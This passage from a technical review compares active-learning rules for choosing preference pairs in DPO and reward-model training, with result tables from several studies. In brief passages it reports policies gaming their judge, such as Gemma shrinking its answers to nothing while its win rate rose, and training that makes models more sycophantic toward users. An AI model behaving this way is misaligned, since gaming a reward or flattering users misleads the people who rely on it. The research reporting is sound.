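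### Fewer labels, but not clearly less computing

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs chosen by the new rules were better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by the older active rules. Reward models needed more labels, about 40,000 pairs, to match the results of the full dataset without active selection.

Random selection with DPO ended far below DRTS, so the number of labels saved partly reflects where the curves level off, as in the DeepMind experiments.

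Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU hours, rating them took another 600, and training the ensemble and choosing pairs took 32. The researchers rated every response in advance so they could compare the rules quickly, but in normal use the judge would rate only two of the 30 responses per prompt. Based on their figures, 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS would take about 110 GPU hours, including ratings, and 5,000 would take about 55. Generating and rating 60,000 random pairs would take about 80. The method therefore clearly saves resources only if people supply the labels.

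### Other training algorithms

The researchers also trained policies with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use the same kind of pairs but different losses:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
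| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |

DRTS outscored random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO, and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead is no larger than the standard deviation across seeds. Switching from DPO to SimPO improved the random policy by 0.120, more than any selection rule improved the DPO policy. However, random selection needed a large dataset to perform this well, while the new rules reached their best scores with far fewer pairs.

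Infomax failed with every algorithm. With IPO, the policy's accuracy on the math test fell from 76 percent to almost zero.

The large lead under DPO may therefore be due as much to this DPO setup as to the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained on pairs from the UltraFeedback rule gained 7 points with DPO and 57 with SimPO. Pan and colleagues gained 21 points with DPO on pairs with modest gaps, using similar prompts. The ETH version of DPO may have been poor at learning from such pairs, which would make a rule that finds large gaps look especially good.

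### A pool with enough bad answers

DRTS can find a large gap only if the pool contains one. The researchers tested this by restricting the pool and training with DPO:

| Response pool | Policy, mean gain with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

With only the 15 largest models, DRTS did worse than random selection from the full pool. A laboratory that collects responses only from its best models would be in a similar position. The small mixed pool kept most of the benefit with a third of the responses, so adding a few weak models may be enough.

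Variety among the models that write the responses also matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs from just two models, with 32 and 0.6 billion parameters. Its average score rose by 0.2 points, compared with 3.2 points when trained on a mixed preference dataset.

The results are less clear when a single policy writes all the responses, as in online training. Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with a large difference in implied reward and found no gain over random selection. Xiao and colleagues found that a wide gap helped with responses from a single policy, but they drew 200 responses per prompt and used a separate reward model to score them.

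### An AI judge and human raters

The judge used no randomness, so it would rate the same response the same way each time, which made some comparisons easier than they would be with people. Human raters often disagree when two responses are about equally good, which would add noise to the pairs that double Thompson sampling tends to choose. This noise would affect DRTS less, since most people can tell a good answer from a very bad one, so the new rules' lead might be larger with human raters.

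But human labels are also least valuable on such pairs. On AlpacaEval data, the judge agreed with people only 62.7 percent of the time, and many of the disagreements were presumably over close calls. DRTS and DeltaUCB would rarely send close calls to raters, so a project that used these methods would collect little data on how people choose between two good answers.

A large gap in quality can also come with other differences that nobody meant to reward. The policy trained on a preference for three headings over two went on to write 81. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), training other models, including Tülu 3 8B SFT, to prefer a large Qwen model's answers to a small one's can make them more likely to agree with whatever users say, even if the training prompts have nothing to do with agreement. A judge that compares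 the two answers only on quality would still prefer the large model's, so its labels would not correct this.

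## Selecting comparisons without an ensemble

Random selection produced better policies than both older ensemble rules in the ETH comparison, so an ensemble isn't automatically worth the extra computation. Other methods rank comparisons using a single model's probabilities, features or gradients. Several beat random selection in the papers that introduced them, but researchers have rarely tested them directly against selection by ensemble disagreement.

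### Entropy and margins from the policy itself

A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, so it can score pairs without any extra network. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested two scores based on the policy. The first is the entropy of its responses to a prompt, which they estimated from eight samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8}\log\pi(y_n \mid x).$$

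Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so prompts that call for long answers also tend to have higher entropy.

The other score is the margin between the implicit rewards $\hat r$ of two responses:

$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big|.$$

To find comparisons on which the policy is confidently wrong, they labeled the pairs with the largest margins, the opposite of choosing predictions close to 0.5. A combined rule kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then picked the pairs with the largest margins from those prompts.

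In each round, GPT-4 labeled 128 new comparisons, and the researchers retrained the original model on all the labels so far. One model completed movie reviews in a positive tone and the other summarized Reddit posts. Both had about 800 million parameters. The win rates, again judged by GPT-4, are averages over nine runs:

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
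| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, the combined rule did slightly better than random selection with about a third fewer labels (512 rather than 768). On summaries, it did better with 384 labels than random selection did with 512, though the curve for random selection was almost flat there. With only the first 128 labels, no rule had a clear advantage. This is expected for the margin rule, because all implicit rewards start at zero.

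Muldrew and colleagues argue that wide margins help because DPO changes the policy most when it is confidently wrong. A surprising label does have more effect than an expected one, as with a reward model. With a margin of 2, the policy gives one response an 88 percent chance of winning, so the update has a weight of 0.88 if the label contradicts that prediction and 0.12 if it confirms it. A toss-up always has a weight of 0.5. Confident predictions therefore produce larger weights on average only if more than half of them are wrong.

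Wide margins may also help because the update depends partly on how much the two responses differ. Two nearly identical responses barely change the policy, whichever one the labeler prefers. This explanation would fit the results on delta learning.

### Information in the reward model's features

For a reward model with a linear head, a formula can replace the sampling that an ensemble of heads does. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ for the predicted probability that the first one wins. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a set of labels reveals about the head's weights, is

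$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top.$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest when either response is about equally likely to be preferred, and the matrix $d_i d_i^\top$ records which features differ. With enough labels, the inverse of $\mathcal{I}$ approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses the batch that gives $\mathcal{I}$ the largest determinant. This minimizes the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

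Suppose the only features are length and citations. In comparisons A and B, the responses differ only by one unit of length, and the predicted probability is 0.5. In comparison C, they differ only by one unit of citations, and the probability is 0.8. Labeling A and B gives an information matrix with a determinant of 0, because neither comparison varies citations. Labeling A and C gives a determinant of 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. D-optimal design therefore picks A and C, while a rule that considers only how close the probabilities are to 0.5 would pick A and B.

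The method is closely related to BALD. Adding one comparison to those already labeled raises the logarithm of the determinant by

$$\log\big(1+p(1-p)s^2\big), \qquad s^2=d^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}d,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the predicted score difference. When $s$ is small, half of this increase is about $p(1-p)s^2/2$, which is also the approximate BALD score of an ensemble with that variance. Like an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone, however, the formula gives a score of zero to any two responses with identical features.

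In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested D-optimal design on requests to an AI assistant. They trained small reward models on embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the last hidden layer as the features. A larger reward model simulated the rater. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, scored 20,000 possible pairs and labeled between 125 and 1,000 of them.

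Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, and D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, both for ranking responses and for picking the best of 500. It did so whether or not the calculation included information from earlier labels. They present the results as learning curves and don't state how many labels were saved.

BatchBALD was among the rules that did worse. This is the closest these studies come to a direct comparison with ensemble disagreement. But BatchBALD can take its predictions from other Bayesian models, such as networks with dropout, so the result may be only weak evidence about ensembles. The experiment also did not include the variance rule or prior networks.

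Finding the exact best batch would take too long, so Shen and colleagues used an approximation. They started from the whole candidate set and scored each comparison by how quickly the determinant falls as that comparison's weight decreases. If the set contains 100 copies of one comparison, each copy gets about a hundredth of the score of a comparison unlike all the others. This keeps duplicates from filling the batch, but it could leave out a common type of comparison.

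They found that every rule worked better when the rater could compare responses to different prompts. A simulated rater can do this by comparing two scores, but a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good answer about taxes.

### Gradients of the whole language model

For a linear head, the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights is just the features. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, extended the idea to the whole language model by using gradients of DPO's implicit reward. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients for two responses, the score is

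$$\sqrt{(g_1-g_2)^\top V^{-1}(g_1-g_2)},$$

where $V$ adds up the matrices $(g_1-g_2)(g_1-g_2)^\top$ for all the comparisons chosen so far. A comparison scores high if training on it would change the model in a direction that earlier choices have not covered. The method updates $V$ after every choice, even before the label arrives, so a near-duplicate immediately loses much of its score.

Mehta and colleagues also proposed choosing comparisons by a confidence interval around DPO's implicit reward, but the guarantees for their main method don't apply to this version. Lin and colleagues prove that their score bounds the error in the predicted reward difference, but the proof covers very wide, fully connected networks, not the transformers in their experiments.

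A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so the researchers calculated gradients only for low-rank adapters and compressed each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. They also scaled every gradient to the same norm, because otherwise the length of a response would affect its score.

The experiments used Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, a reward model labeled 50 of 3,000 available pairs. Policies trained on the pairs that ActiveDPO chose generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs from two other active rules. Again, the paper shows curves but doesn't give the number of labels saved, and the reward model that labeled the pairs also scored the policies.

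One of the competing rules, APO, assumes a linear reward. It was at a disadvantage because it kept using responses from the initial model, while the other methods generated new ones each round. The other competing rule, from Muldrew and colleagues, did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2. Lin and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs with wide margins finds mistakes early in training but later yields mostly pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

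They also found that the best preference data depended on the model. After they fine-tuned Gemma on two different sets of examples, the preference data that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. If this is common, labels chosen for one model may be less useful for its successor.

### Uncertainty about the score or about the winner

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that classical design criteria optimize the wrong quantity. To predict which response wins, a reward model only has to get the sign of the score difference right. D-optimal design instead reduces uncertainty about the head's weights, and the related G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any score difference.

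Their rule therefore subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of its confidence interval:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D-\big|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big|.$$

Here $D$ is the half-width, and the result is positive only if the interval includes zero. Three comparisons show how this changes the choice:

| Comparison | Estimated difference | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
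|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

The classical criteria choose A because its interval is so wide, even though the first response almost certainly wins. Uncertainty sampling chooses C, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. The new rule chooses B.

In theory, the new rule can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 comparisons that share no features, and the true score difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Leaving out constants and logarithms, G-optimal selection needs about 10,000 labels to get every winner right, while the new rule needs about 200. G-optimal selection needs more because it keeps collecting labels for all 100 comparisons until the winner of the hardest one is clear.

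However, getting every winner right can take many labels. If raters choose one response 51 percent of the time, it takes about 9,600 independent labels to distinguish that reliably from a toss-up, and the answer hardly matters. The size of the score difference can matter even when the winner is clear, because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. A policy may learn quite different things depending on whether the true difference on comparison A is 0.5 or 5.5.

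Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human choices from Anthropic's dataset, whereas the other three studies used simulated raters. They trained a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings, chose 50 comparisons at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four active rules. D-optimal design improved quickly and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

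Reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the new rule also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals for the gains included zero. None of the baselines used an ensemble.

### A broader test against random pairs

Oh and colleagues tested the combined entropy and margin rule with four newer models: Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples each. The simulated raters were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

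They measured each policy's win rate against the model before DPO, and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The benchmarks can reveal collapse, in which a policy satisfies the judge but loses its general abilities. Every result is an average of three runs. These five show how much the outcome varied:

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selection | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selection |
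|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the selection rule gave no consistent gain in win rate. Their full results are somewhat worse for the rule, since random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge.

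The clearest benefit of selection was preventing Gemma from collapsing on the harmlessness task with two of the judges. In one collapse, with Beaver as the judge, Gemma's responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing while its win rate rose above 70 percent. A judge trained for safety may well rate an empty response above a risky one.

This protection may be partly luck. For Gemma with Beaver, the benchmark changes under random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points. Three runs would give that figure if one lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. By the same reasoning, about six of the 81 runs with random selection collapsed, compared with three of the 81 with non-random selection. One of those three was Llama with DeBERTa on the instruction task, where random selection caused no collapse.

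Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the policy, about 20 times the 9 seconds for random selection. This delay is a serious drawback when a reward model supplies the labels almost instantly. It matters much less with human raters, because the extra three minutes are less than the five a rater can take on a single comparison.

The size of the label budget may help explain why the rule worked for Muldrew and colleagues in 2024 but not for Oh and colleagues. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, when a policy still has a lot to learn about the rater's preferences. The newer models may also have had less to gain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Since the rule uses no ensemble, its failure is only indirect evidence about disagreement. But it shows that a selection method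 should beat random pairs across several models and judges before anyone relies on it.

### Deciding whether a person or an AI labels a comparison

A project can also use uncertainty to decide who labels a comparison, with people judging the difficult ones and a model labeling the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a simple version for DPO that measures uncertainty by the model's own predicted probability and trains partly on the model's labels.

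*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a stronger language model, rather than a person, to judge the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. Sending the judge the most uncertain 2 percent of pairs raised accuracy on a benchmark from 68.0 to 68.7 percent. A much larger gain was hardly possible, because if the reward model gets half of those pairs right by guessing, even a perfect judge would add only one percentage point.

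Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, used agreement among a model's own answers to decide which comparisons to send to a more reliable labeler. The method was designed for questions with a definite final answer:

1. The model answers each question eight times.
2. A response with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the least common answer becomes the rejected one.
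3. If the most common answer appears in only a few of the eight responses, the pair is a candidate for outside labeling. The pairs with the least agreement go first.
4. Some pairs with high agreement also go to the outside labeler, if the question is unlike those on which earlier labels confirmed the model's choice.
5. The model trains on the outside labels, on its own labels for the remaining high-agreement pairs, and on new questions that it writes and labels itself.

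Step 4 addresses errors that every answer repeats, which agreement can't reveal. Ensembles have the same weakness. In the final round with Llama 3 8B, the model's preference was wrong on 83 to 87 percent of the pairs this step selected. It was wrong on 70 to 74 percent of the pairs chosen for having the lowest agreement within the same high-agreement group.

The outside labeler was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and it labeled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. Final accuracy was as follows:

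| Model and test | Random | Best entropy or margin rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school math | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, competition math | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, grade-school math | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, competition math | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, physics | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

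CoAct needed 300 to 900 outside labels to match the final accuracy that random selection reached with 1,200, or 25% to 75% fewer. The entropy and margin rules also did better in these tests than in those of Oh and colleagues. However, Xu and colleagues say the margin rule chooses comparisons with low confidence, which is the reverse of the original rule, so they may have tested a different one.

Much of CoAct's improvement over random selection comes from the training data it adds to the outside labels. On grade-school math with Llama 3, the outside labels alone gave an accuracy of 36.4 percent, only about two points above random selection. Adding the model's own labels raised it to 41.2 percent, and then adding new questions raised it to 43.6 percent. Choosing which comparisons got outside labels mattered more on physics, where those labels alone gave 13.5 percent, about four points above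 random selection.

The paper also includes a theoretical estimate of what AI labels are worth. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of them are wrong at random, $N_{\text{AI}}$ AI labels add as much as

$$N_{\text{AI}}(1-2\epsilon)^2$$

correct ones. An AI label with a 10 percent error rate is then worth 0.64 of a correct label, and one with a 30 percent error rate only 0.16. But AI errors are often systematic. If a model always prefers longer answers, more of its labels will reinforce the mistake instead of averaging it out.

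The method would also be hard to apply to open-ended requests, since eight versions of a letter have no common final answer to count. HyPER, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by predicting how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels. It then assigns comparisons to people or to an AI to match the mixture with the best predicted performance. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that HyPER's experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, but not training a policy.

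That paper also considers whose preferences the labels represent. When people label some comparisons and an AI labels the rest, which ones people label affects how accurately the training data reflect different groups. The paper's method therefore chooses comparisons for people to label by the expected benefit across simulated people with different preferences, rather than by the model's uncertainty alone.
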